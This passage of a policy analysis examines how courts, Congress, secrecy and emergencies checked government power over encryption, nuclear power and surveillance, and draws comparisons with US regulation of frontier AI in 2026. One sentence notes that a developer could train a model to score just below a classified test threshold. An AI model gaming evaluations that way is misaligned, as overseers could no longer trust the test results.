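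| Autumn 2026: the White House's SI Force tells frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors | Attention to AI risk had surged | The incidents alarmed security officials directly; some company leaders were asking for regulation |
| November 2026: BIS tightens chip controls on foreign data centres | BIS filed the rule 13 days after the election | The Treasury and National Security Council directed the drafting; Chinese access to chips was an old concern |
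| December 2026: members of Congress publish stronger frontier AI bills | Democrats had just won large majorities | Representatives had introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July; the incidents gave sponsors new arguments |

Public pressure probably had the most influence on how officials treated data centres and child safety. Officials had little reason of their own to exempt those subjects from a plan to remove state regulation, and residents and parents had made their concerns clear. The evidence of public influence is weakest for the chip rule, despite its timing, because officials couldn't easily have planned and written such a complicated rule in less than two weeks.

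It is harder to tell whether public opinion led to the order to hire auditors. Officials could have been worried that a model had broken into a real company's systems, whatever the polls showed. But Trump had opposed slowing AI down, and the order let him respond to the public without giving up that position. Both motives could have contributed, and the discussions that would distinguish them aren't public.

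### Opinion against money and national security

People who think public opinion now constrains AI policy can point to the failure of the industry's biggest general election bet. Leading the Future had hoped to make politicians afraid of regulating AI. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of doing so, and he thinks companies will soften their opposition to regulation as they prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2029. He predicts that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, will pass in the first few months of 2027.

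The other view is that very little has changed on the issues the federal government cares about most. The Pentagon got eight companies to accept "lawful operational use" in the spring, although surveys showed wide distrust of AI. Trump kept citing competition with China as a reason not to slow down, even though 67% of adults disapproved of how he handled AI. Congress had not passed any of the major frontier AI bills by early December.

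Industry spending supports this second view less than it would have in 2025, because the AI industry now funds both sides. Public First's supporters want regulation, but their interests can differ from the public's. Anthropic would benefit from some rules and be harmed by others, and voters may want things that neither network is funding, such as a halt to data centres. Companies on both sides can also shape the details of a law that the public broadly supports, such as its testing standards, because those details get little public attention.

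National security arguments are likely to remain more effective than campaign spending. They work inside the executive branch, where officials can act without winning a vote, and a serious attack could make them popular with the public too. But they are less persuasive to a county board deciding whether to allow a data center next to a school.

The election's main effect in Congress is on who controls the agenda. Representative Greg Casar said before the vote that a Democratic House would call the chief executives of AI companies to testify, and the new majority can do this without the president's consent. Passing a law is harder. Even with the largest majorities Hashim thought possible, including 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would be 11 votes short of an override in the Senate and 29 short in the House.

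## Encryption and nuclear power as historical cases

Most disputes over AI are less than two years old, so they can't show how the checks work together over a long period. Encryption and nuclear power have much longer records. The government began trying to restrict civilian encryption in 1977 and dropped most of its controls in 2000. It began promoting nuclear power in 1954, but utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978.

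### Researchers who published anyway

Until the 1970s the government did nearly all American research on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method that let people who had never met exchange secret messages. Three MIT researchers soon turned it into a system, called RSA, that companies could sell.

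Fischer and colleagues describe how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to slow encryption research. In 1977 NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of the research, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control of the field. Fred Weingarten, who ran the foundation's computer research division, disputed this. The NSA backed down, though the foundation agreed to let it review grant proposals.

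That July an NSA employee warned an engineering society that papers at its October conference might break federal law. The conference went ahead, but Stanford's lawyers, who were willing to defend Hellman, couldn't promise to defend his students, so he presented their work himself. In 1978 the NSA used secrecy orders to block patents by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, a freelance inventor. Both orders became news, and the NSA withdrew them.

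The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, argued that published research could show an enemy where a code was weak. Researchers answered that a good encryption system is secure even if everyone knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. That answer addressed the safety of American codes but not the NSA's other problem, that foreign governments could use the same research to build codes the NSA couldn't break.

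A group of academics and NSA staff settled on voluntary review, in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publishing. The NSA rarely asked for changes. In 1989 it asked Xerox to suppress a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer who opposed the decision leaked the paper, and the NSA dropped its request.

### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s companies were preparing to sell encryption to ordinary customers, and police feared that wiretaps would stop working. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones. The chip encrypted calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves.

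Companies didn't have to use Clipper. The administration hoped to make it the standard by buying Clipper phones for the government and letting companies export them, while export controls restricted rival products. Its best argument was that Clipper only preserved a legal power that Congress had granted police long before.

At a Senate hearing in May 1994, Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose Clipper, the one code whose keys the US government held, according to testimony collected by Elon University. He accepted that criminals might have to use Clipper to talk to legitimate businesses if it became the standard, but he worried that it would hurt American sales abroad.

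The public didn't like the plan either. In a poll of 1,000 Americans published by Time (1994), two-thirds said that protecting the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving wiretaps. After pollsters told them about Clipper, 80% opposed it. Few had probably thought about the chip before, so the 80% shows how they reacted to a short description of it. The government had already adopted Clipper as a federal standard before the poll, in February 1994 according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). It did so despite about 320 formal comments, nearly all critical.

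In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, reported a flaw in the Clipper chip. Each encrypted call carried a block of data that identified which chip's key police needed. The receiving chip checked this block against a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore generate fake blocks until the chip accepted one, and then use the government's strong encryption without giving police access to the call. This undermined Clipper's purpose of preserving police access, though it didn't expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers.

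Few customers other than the government bought Clipper phones. The administration then asked companies to arrange for private organisations to hold the keys, and from 1996 it offered looser export rules to those that agreed. The government had adopted Clipper despite critical comments, but it could not make people buy the phones.

### Export controls and industry losses

Export controls were much harder to avoid. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed permission to sell it abroad, and officials rarely gave it. The versions they did allow were weak. In 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's browser.

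A 1996 National Research Council report, summarised by Fischer and colleagues, found that the controls also made strong encryption harder to get in the United States, because many companies developed only an exportable product. Studies put the industry's lost sales in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but companies had a reason to favour high estimates, and nobody could measure lost sales directly. The better evidence against the controls was that foreign companies already sold strong encryption. Steve Walker, a former NSA official, told a House subcommittee in October 1993 that the government was succeeding "only in crippling a vital American industry's exporting ability."

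In November 1993 Maria Cantwell, then a member of the House and later a senator who fought the AI moratorium, prepared a bill to free widely available encryption software from most controls. Two days before a vote, Vice President Al Gore wrote to her promising a new approach, and she dropped the bill. By 1999 more than half of the House had sponsored another bill to relax the controls, but the committees responsible for defence and intelligence had rewritten it to do nearly the opposite. Congress passed neither bill, but the second still showed the administration that most House members would publicly support a change.

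### *Bernstein*, *Junger* and code as speech

Then as now, an exporter who wanted to sue usually needed a constitutional claim, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) notes. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, made one in 1995. He wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and officials had told him he needed a licence.

Bernstein argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. He said the licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that he needed the government's permission before he could speak. The government answered that it was controlling what the code did, because anyone who ran the program could encrypt messages with it, whether or not they learned anything from reading it.

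A trial judge ruled for Bernstein in 1997 and barred enforcement of the rules, but the order was on hold during the appeal, as Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* notes. On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for Bernstein, 2–1. The panel didn't hold that all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Myron Bright, one of the two judges in the majority, also had doubts. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* quotes him as accepting that code has "a functional purpose of controlling computers" and suggesting that the Supreme Court might review the case.

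Less than five months after the panel's ruling, on September 30, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* and ordered a rehearing en banc. The rehearing never took place because the government announced that it was changing the rules. The case returned to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it wouldn't enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. Fischer and colleagues incorrectly write that the case went on to the Supreme Court.

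Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption code is mainly a tool. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It didn't strike down the export rules, but sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the revised rules. *Junger* is therefore the firmer precedent, but it came three months after the government relaxed its controls.

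### Why the controls eased in 2000

The January 2000 rule let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a government review. People could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Restrictions remained for countries under sanctions.

The courts can't have been the main cause. The White House had already relaxed the controls in September 1998, eight months before the panel ruled for Bernstein, and no order in his case had freed exporters generally. Foreign competition, lobbying by software companies and the growth of online shopping all gave the administration reasons to go further. But it announced the larger change on September 16, 1999, while asking the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its loss in Bernstein's case. The litigation probably influenced the rule's treatment of source code more than its treatment of retail products,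 because Bernstein and Junger had both sued over source code, which few companies needed to publish.

The controls had also done part of what the NSA wanted, since for more than two decades much of the commercial software sold around the world had weak encryption or none. After 2000 the NSA pursued the same aim by secretly working to weaken commercial encryption products and standards, as documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed.

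Public opinion was also less settled than it had looked in 1994. A week after the September 11 attacks, *Clarification and exact wording of encryption poll question* (McCullagh, 2001) corrected the journalist Declan McCullagh's report of a poll that supposedly found majority support for laws against encryption. Senator Judd Gregg called for such a law that month but soon dropped the idea. When the FBI tried to make Apple unlock an iPhone in 2016, Apple could cite the encryption cases to support its argument that code is speech.

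### A commission that promoted and regulated nuclear power

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage the use of nuclear power and regulate its safety. Giving one agency both jobs made some sense in 1954, when nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the government. But requiring an expensive safety feature made it harder for the AEC to encourage the use of nuclear power.

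Local residents could sometimes stop a plant. In 1964 a California utility dropped its plan for a reactor at Bodega Bay after opponents drew attention to an earthquake fault at the site. Nationally, the AEC met little resistance until Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970 and required every federal agency to study the environmental effects of its major decisions.

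The AEC took 11 months to adopt rules under the new law, and the rules were narrow. Its licensing boards didn't have to consider environmental harm, such as the effect of a plant's hot water on a river, unless someone raised it. Nobody could raise such issues in hearings announced before March 1971. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay sued.

On July 23, 1971, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the AEC. In the opinion, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1971), Judge Skelly Wright wrote that Congress had not meant the Act to be "a paper tiger". He added that judges would rarely overturn an agency's final balance of costs and benefits, but would make it go through every required step, even if that caused delay and expense. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) observed that the ruling also put all other federal agencies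 on notice.

The AEC didn't appeal. It rewrote its rules and had to do new reviews of plants already under way. In Midland, Michigan, the ruling came on the last day of the safety hearings for two reactors, and the AEC then began a long environmental review of them.

Critics meanwhile attacked the AEC's work on safety. Hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown ran from January 1972 to July 1973. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC and divided its work between two new agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate energy research agency took over promotion. Both started on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle 2025). Distrust of the AEC was only one motive for the law. According to a Senate report, it would also bring together scattered energy research, which had become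 urgent after the oil embargo of 1973.

### *Vermont Yankee* and the limits on judges

The D.C. Circuit continued to rule against nuclear regulators. In 1976 it overturned a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear waste, largely because the AEC hadn't let opponents question its experts under oath. It also sent back the permit for the Midland reactors, partly because the AEC had not considered whether saving energy could make them unnecessary.

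The Supreme Court unanimously reversed both decisions in April 1978. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Justice Rehnquist (1978) held that judges generally can't make an agency follow more procedures than Congress requires. Otherwise, he reasoned, agencies would protect themselves by holding a full trial before every rule. He thought it bordered on "the Kafkaesque" to undo seven years of work on Midland because one report hadn't explained some known problems. Congress had decided to try nuclear energy, and any decision to stop belonged to Congress or the states.

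Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) said the decision's likely effect on judicial review was disputed but potentially substantial. The rule still applies, so someone who challenges an AI regulation today usually can't get a judge to order a hearing that no statute requires.

Despite the decision, the utility abandoned the Midland plant in 1984 after spending about $4 billion on it. The plant was far over budget, and parts of it were sinking into poorly compacted soil.

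### Three Mile Island and the states

On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve and operator errors caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and then required expensive changes to plants. It also began requiring emergency plans for the surrounding area.

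The planning requirement gave local governments a new way to oppose nuclear plants. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that people could not safely evacuate the area around the nearly finished Shoreham plant and declined to take part in an evacuation plan. The plant cost almost $6 billion and never entered commercial service.

States could also block nuclear plants before they were built. In 1976 California banned new reactors until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Two utilities argued that federal law pre-empted the ban, but in April 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). Justice Byron White wrote that Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government but left states to decide whether they needed a plant and could afford it. Federal law promoted nuclear power,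 he wrote, but not "at all costs". California said its concern was economic, because a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, and the Court accepted this explanation.

*California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) notes that the result surprised many observers, because the Court sided with the NRC in two other nuclear cases that term. But the decision had little practical effect at first, because utilities weren't trying to build new reactors anyway. Six days after it, the *New York Times* ran an article headlined "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban" (cited in *States in Energy Regulation*, 1983).

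### Opposition, costs and demand

Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 to 1978, and then none for the rest of the century. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The collapse began four or five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't explain it. National opinion can't easily explain it either, since supporters of new plants generally outnumbered opponents in polls until about 1979.

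Slower growth in demand fits the timing much better. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis and less than half as fast afterwards. In a 1982 case about energy regulation, the US Supreme Court described utilities in this period as "plagued with increasing costs" and using their plants less efficiently. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which opposition to nuclear power wouldn't explain.

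Cost overruns made the problem worse. The 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average, partly because of poor management, high interest rates, and safety rules that changed during construction.

These costs are hard to separate from public opposition. Opponents pressed for some of the new rules and used hearings and lawsuits to delay plants, and each year of delay added interest on billions of dollars of debt. State officials also decided how much of the bill customers would pay. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Supreme Court had let state utility commissions decide how to divide the cost of abandoned plants between customers and companies. A utility that might not recover its money had good reason not to order another reactor.

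Lower demand and higher costs were therefore probably the main causes of the fall in orders before 1979. Public opposition probably mattered more afterwards. It was decisive at Shoreham and made a recovery less likely even where a state might have wanted one.

### Which checks acted, and how fast

| | Encryption | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | To keep strong encryption out of general use | To have companies build many reactors |
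| First check to act | Researchers, their universities and one official at their funder, within months in 1977 | Local opposition to single plants in the 1960s; nationally, a court in 1971 |
| Time until the policy largely failed | About 23 years | About 20 years, until orders collapsed |
| Main reasons | Foreign competition and industry pressure, with some help from Congress and the courts | Falling demand and rising costs, with help from opponents and the states |
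| Afterwards | Looser export rules, and secret efforts to weaken encryption | Promotion continued under another agency, and existing reactors kept running |

Researchers could act quickly against the NSA because publishing a paper took only a few willing people. Opponents of nuclear power needed Congress to pass an environmental law before they could win a national case. Market conditions affected the outcome of both disputes more than any single ruling did. After losing *Bernstein*, the government kept its export rules in force for months. The nuclear industry won *Vermont Yankee* but received almost no new orders.

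### How AI compares with encryption

An AI model, like an encryption program, is software that people can copy easily, and foreign developers can build their own. In 2026 the government banned exports of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and lifted the ban after several weeks, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* objects that the United States has no unique abilities to protect and that officials published no evidence of the danger. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* gives the case for acting early, which is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The NSA could have made the same argument about encryption in 1977, and would have been right that the spread was permanent.

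The legal position is similar too. Export decisions remain largely exempt from ordinary court review, so a developer who wanted to publish a model's weights would probably argue that the weights are speech. *Junger* would help, but only to a limited extent. Judge Bright sided with Bernstein because programmers use source code to communicate with each other, but people can't read weights that way.

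Anyone with an ordinary computer could run strong encryption in the 1990s, whereas the most advanced AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which the government can control more easily than software. It can also adjust which chips may be exported. In January it allowed H200 chips to go to China, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes as just below the frontier. Cremean (2025), in a law journal article on AI export controls, argues that controls on AI software have limited effectiveness and treats the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a test of such controls.

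Most Americans who had heard about the Clipper chip wanted the government to leave encryption alone, but most Americans now want more regulation of AI. Developers who resist controls on models therefore can't count on the public support that cryptographers had.

### How AI compares with nuclear power

Under the three frontier AI bills of December 2026, the Commerce Department, like the AEC, would have two jobs that can conflict. It promotes exports of American AI, and the bills would also put a regulator there with power to block dangerous models. Congress could put the regulator in a separate agency, as it did in 1974, so that the same officials would not have to trade safety against sales. But since *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the head of either agency.

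Data centres resemble reactors because they are large, need a lot of power and water, require a physical site, and are expensive to delay for long. The federal government couldn't make California accept a reactor that the state considered a bad investment, and it has no general authority to make a county accept a data centre.

A nuclear plant needed one federal licence before construction and another before it could operate. For each application, opponents could join a hearing, which produced a written record, and challenge the decision in court. AI developers generally don't need a licence to train or release a model in the United States, so opponents have no similar hearing to join and no licence to ask a court to cancel.

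Utilities could also respond to high costs by burning coal or building no new plants, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. AI companies have no obvious substitute for large models, and demand for these models is growing. If investors lost confidence in AI, companies might cancel data centres as quickly as utilities cancelled reactors, but they could keep using the models they had already trained.

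## How secrecy and emergency weaken the checks

Opponents of the Midland and Shoreham reactors could read the utilities' plans, speak at hearings and go to court. Every check on the government similarly depends on people who know what officials are doing, have a right to contest it and have enough time to do so. When officials act in secret, voters and most members of Congress don't know there is anything to object to. The people affected usually can't sue either, because they need evidence of their own injury to have standing. In an emergency, people may know what officials are doing but not have time to stop it.

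### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

By the end of the Second World War, the Manhattan Project had spent about $2.2 billion developing the atomic bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The War Department first used money that Congress had approved for other purposes. Patterson (1945), the department's under secretary, wrote in a memo that this money came from the Army Corps of Engineers' budget and a fund for speeding up production. When the department needed more, he and General George Marshall told a House subcommittee about the project "in a general way" in secret sessions.

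By 1944 the sums were too large for this. War Secretary Henry Stimson explained the project to a few leaders of both parties, and Congress then approved $800 million in a clause that didn't mention a bomb. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the number of legislators who knew at eight. In the podcast *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024), a reporter who searched for their records counts seven. Eight would have been 1.5% of the 531 members, though others had heard something from the secret sessions or from constituents who worked on the project.

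The leaders told other members that the spending was part of the war effort and beyond questioning, according to the National Constitution Center. Senator Harry Truman, who ran a committee investigating military waste, asked about it anyway, and Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman got a full explanation only in April 1945, after he became president.

Congress kept its formal power over the money, but almost none of its members could judge whether the Manhattan Project was worth the cost or what the military should do with the result. There was a strong reason for secrecy, since Germany might have been building a bomb too. But the secrecy hid the project from Congress better than from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside it. The Army opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500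 “Leaks”* (2014), which also describes the project as a template for later secret programmes.

### The NSA's phone records programme

About three weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect Americans' phone and internet records in bulk. The phone records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Bush also let the NSA intercept some international calls and emails without a warrant, although a 1978 statute required approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. His power was arguably at its "lowest ebb", but nobody outside the government knew enough to argue this in court.

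A few members of Congress knew about the NSA's surveillance programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he couldn't evaluate it because he couldn't discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. Officials inside the executive branch had more effect. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that the whole programme was legal, and he and several colleagues prepared to resign. President Bush changed parts of it, but the NSA went on collecting phone records.

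The special court first approved the phone programme in May 2006, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The judge heard only from government lawyers, who argued that everyone's call records were relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them.

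The court renewed its order about every ninety days, as *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014) notes, but none of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why section 215 allowed the programme until August 2013. The ACLU of Texas argues that this history undermines the common defence that the court supervised the programme rigorously. But in 2009 the judges did restrict the NSA's searches for several months after learning that the agency had been breaking the court's rules.

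### Why the lawsuits failed

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed the NSA's warrantless interception, and a month later the digital rights group EFF sued AT&T for helping, in *Hepting v. AT&T*. EFF had evidence from Mark Klein, a retired technician, who described a secret room in San Francisco where AT&T copied internet traffic for the NSA. The government asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it would expose state secrets, but he refused in July 2006.

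In July 2008 Congress gave phone companies immunity if the attorney general certified that they had acted on written assurances that the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president. This led the judge to dismiss *Hepting* the next year. Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had helped in good faith after an attack, and that companies facing huge damages might refuse to help in the next emergency.

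One phone company, Qwest, had reportedly refused to hand over call records without a court order. The immunity that Congress granted in 2008 gave other companies less reason to follow its example. An AI developer that secretly gave the government its users' conversations could also hope that Congress would protect it afterwards.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) concerned another part of the 2008 law, which lets the NSA target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups said the NSA was very likely to intercept their conversations with foreign clients and sources. Because the government kept its targets secret, they couldn't show that any interception was "certainly impending", and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that they therefore had no standing. The majority said that even if nobody else could sue, that was not a reason to find standing.

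About three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a large collection of classified documents. One was a court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records every day. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of that subsidiary, so it could prove that the government had its records, and it sued within a week. In May 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. Lawyers could have made the same argument in 2006 if they had had a client who could prove that the government had its records.

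PCLOB had also concluded in January 2014 that the programme exceeded the statute, as the law firm Hunton reported. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

### How long it took, and what the reform kept

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk collection before Snowden's disclosures | October 2001 to June 2013 | 11 years 8 months |
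| From the disclosures to the appeals ruling | June 2013 to May 2015 | 1 year 11 months |
| From the ruling to the end of bulk collection | May to November 2015 | 7 months |
| Total | October 2001 to November 2015 | 14 years 2 months |

About 82% of the delay came before the disclosures. *USA Today* had already described the phone programme in May 2006, but officials wouldn't confirm the story, and a newspaper report wasn't enough to win a lawsuit. By contrast, Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme with similar aims, within a year of newspapers attacking it.

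The USA FREEDOM Act, which President Obama signed on June 2, 2015, stopped the government from collecting phone records in bulk under section 215. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could get those connected to a particular number with the special court's approval. PCLOB notes that the government could demand new records daily, along with a second set based on the first. One suspect could therefore lead to the records of everyone he called and everyone they called. In 2017 the NSA had 40 targets under this system and received more than 500 million call records, including duplicates.

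The Act also let independent lawyers argue before the special court in important cases, but it left in place the surveillance of foreigners that the *Clapper* plaintiffs had challenged.

### Two attempts to stop publication

The government has much less power over a secret once a journalist has it. On June 13, 1971, the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of how the United States became involved in Vietnam. The Nixon administration obtained a court order stopping the series, arguing that it endangered national security. On June 30, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government hadn't justified blocking publication.

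The justices wrote separately and disagreed about how much danger would justify an injunction against publishing. Several stressed that Congress had never authorised one. Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1917, an argument much like Justice Black's in the steel seizure case. The ruling protected the newspapers from an order not to publish, but it didn't protect officials who leaked from punishment. The government prosecuted Daniel Ellsberg, who had copied the papers, until a judge dismissed the case over official misconduct.

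In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and factory tours. Under the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule, the design still counted as classified, and the government could ask a court to stop anyone from revealing it. Warren admitted that the article probably wouldn't let anyone build a bomb at home, but he feared that it could help a country develop one faster, and he thought the harm from wrongly allowing publication could never be undone.

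In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by the computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article. The injunction had delayed Morland by about six months, but it couldn't stop other people from working out the same information.

### Could AI research be born secret?

No appeals court ruled on Warren's injunction, so the born secret rule has never had a full constitutional test against a private citizen. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover AI research in general, but if a privately owned model produced a new nuclear weapon design, the design would arguably be secret under the Act.

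A president couldn't extend it to AI by executive order. The ordinary classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which normally leaves out what a company discovers with its own money. Congress would have to pass a new law.

The government would argue, as it did to persuade Warren, that some information is too dangerous to release even once. A court might uphold a narrow law for that reason. For example, Congress could forbid anyone to publish a working method for breaking a widely used encryption system until banks and hospitals had replaced it. A developer might still demand compensation for losing the use of its discovery.

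A law that made all advanced AI research secret would very probably violate the First Amendment, because it would stop scientists from publishing a great deal of harmless work, and the government couldn't show that each paper threatened a grave and immediate harm. The original secrecy rule for nuclear weapons research was easier to justify because in 1946 the American government had done most of that research itself, whereas private companies and universities in many countries do AI research.

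### The classified review of new models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on the security of advanced AI. Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government early access to such a model for 30 days before release. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a passage ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But Breaking Defense points out that a developer can't opt out of the NSA's oversight.

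The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers can do little to contest a designation, because the record is classified and the order sets no clear standard. The White House finished the details of the voluntary scheme by August 1 but didn't publish them. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. So the companies best placed to object knew something about the scheme, while their customers, smaller competitors and most voters knew very little.

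More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. In its complaint, it described a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found (Bot Mutiny 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). It withheld the seven-page framework partly under the exemption for classified information, although Constantin had reported in August that the framework itself wasn't classified.

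Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government might learn from the questions which attacks the NSA fears. But Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the scheme and the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and releasing those wouldn't help anyone cheat on a test.

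### The encryption discoveries

By December 2026, officials and a few companies had kept a more important secret for months. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the government, which made its first public announcement on December 2. In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

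Officials may also have tried to stop the research. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work and has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He doesn't name his sources. The NSA denies that it is slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

If VandeHei is right, the request would have been very hard to challenge. A request isn't a final agency decision, so the Administrative Procedure Act probably wouldn't apply. Only the companies knew about it, and they had reasons to cooperate. After the temporary export ban on Anthropic's models, a developer might not feel free to refuse even a polite request. A bank that relied on the weak encryption had an obvious interest in challenging the request but couldn't have known about it.

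The best argument for the secrecy is that attackers can use a published weakness immediately, while defenders may need years to replace their systems. Security researchers routinely give a company time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. VandeHei thinks the government's handling was sensible and reports that officials feared China might steal the work. Announcing the problem badly can also do damage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged after a week of conflicting warnings, and an official felt the need to say that "the world is not ending".

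But secrecy also put the public at risk, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once it learns how to break the code. Every month without a warning left more data exposed. The NSA also has conflicting interests, because it protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. In this case it did warn the public, and VandeHei says it did so sooner than the companies expected.

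Outsiders can check published findings much more easily than secret ones. On November 30 Anthropic announced a separate, theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, and independent cryptographers could examine it and conclude that it wasn't practical. For the weaknesses disclosed in December, most people had to trust the companies and governments that had seen the details.

### Deference in wartime

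Even when a case reaches court, judges are reluctant to second-guess the military during a war. The D.C. Circuit gave this reluctance as a reason in April 2026, during the war with Iran, when it declined to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. When public support for a president rises after an attack, elected officials feel a similar pressure to defer.

Judicial deference is most dangerous when the government controls the evidence. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the military's claim that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports contradicting that claim from the justices. Researchers later found the evidence, and a judge vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983, 39 years after the Supreme Court's ruling.

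Even in wartime, the Supreme Court has sometimes ruled against presidents, including Truman during the Korean War and Nixon during the Vietnam War. But Truman had seized the steel mills openly, and the justices could read the Pentagon Papers themselves. A judge reviewing an emergency order about an AI model might have to rely on the NSA's classified tests and officials' interpretation of them.

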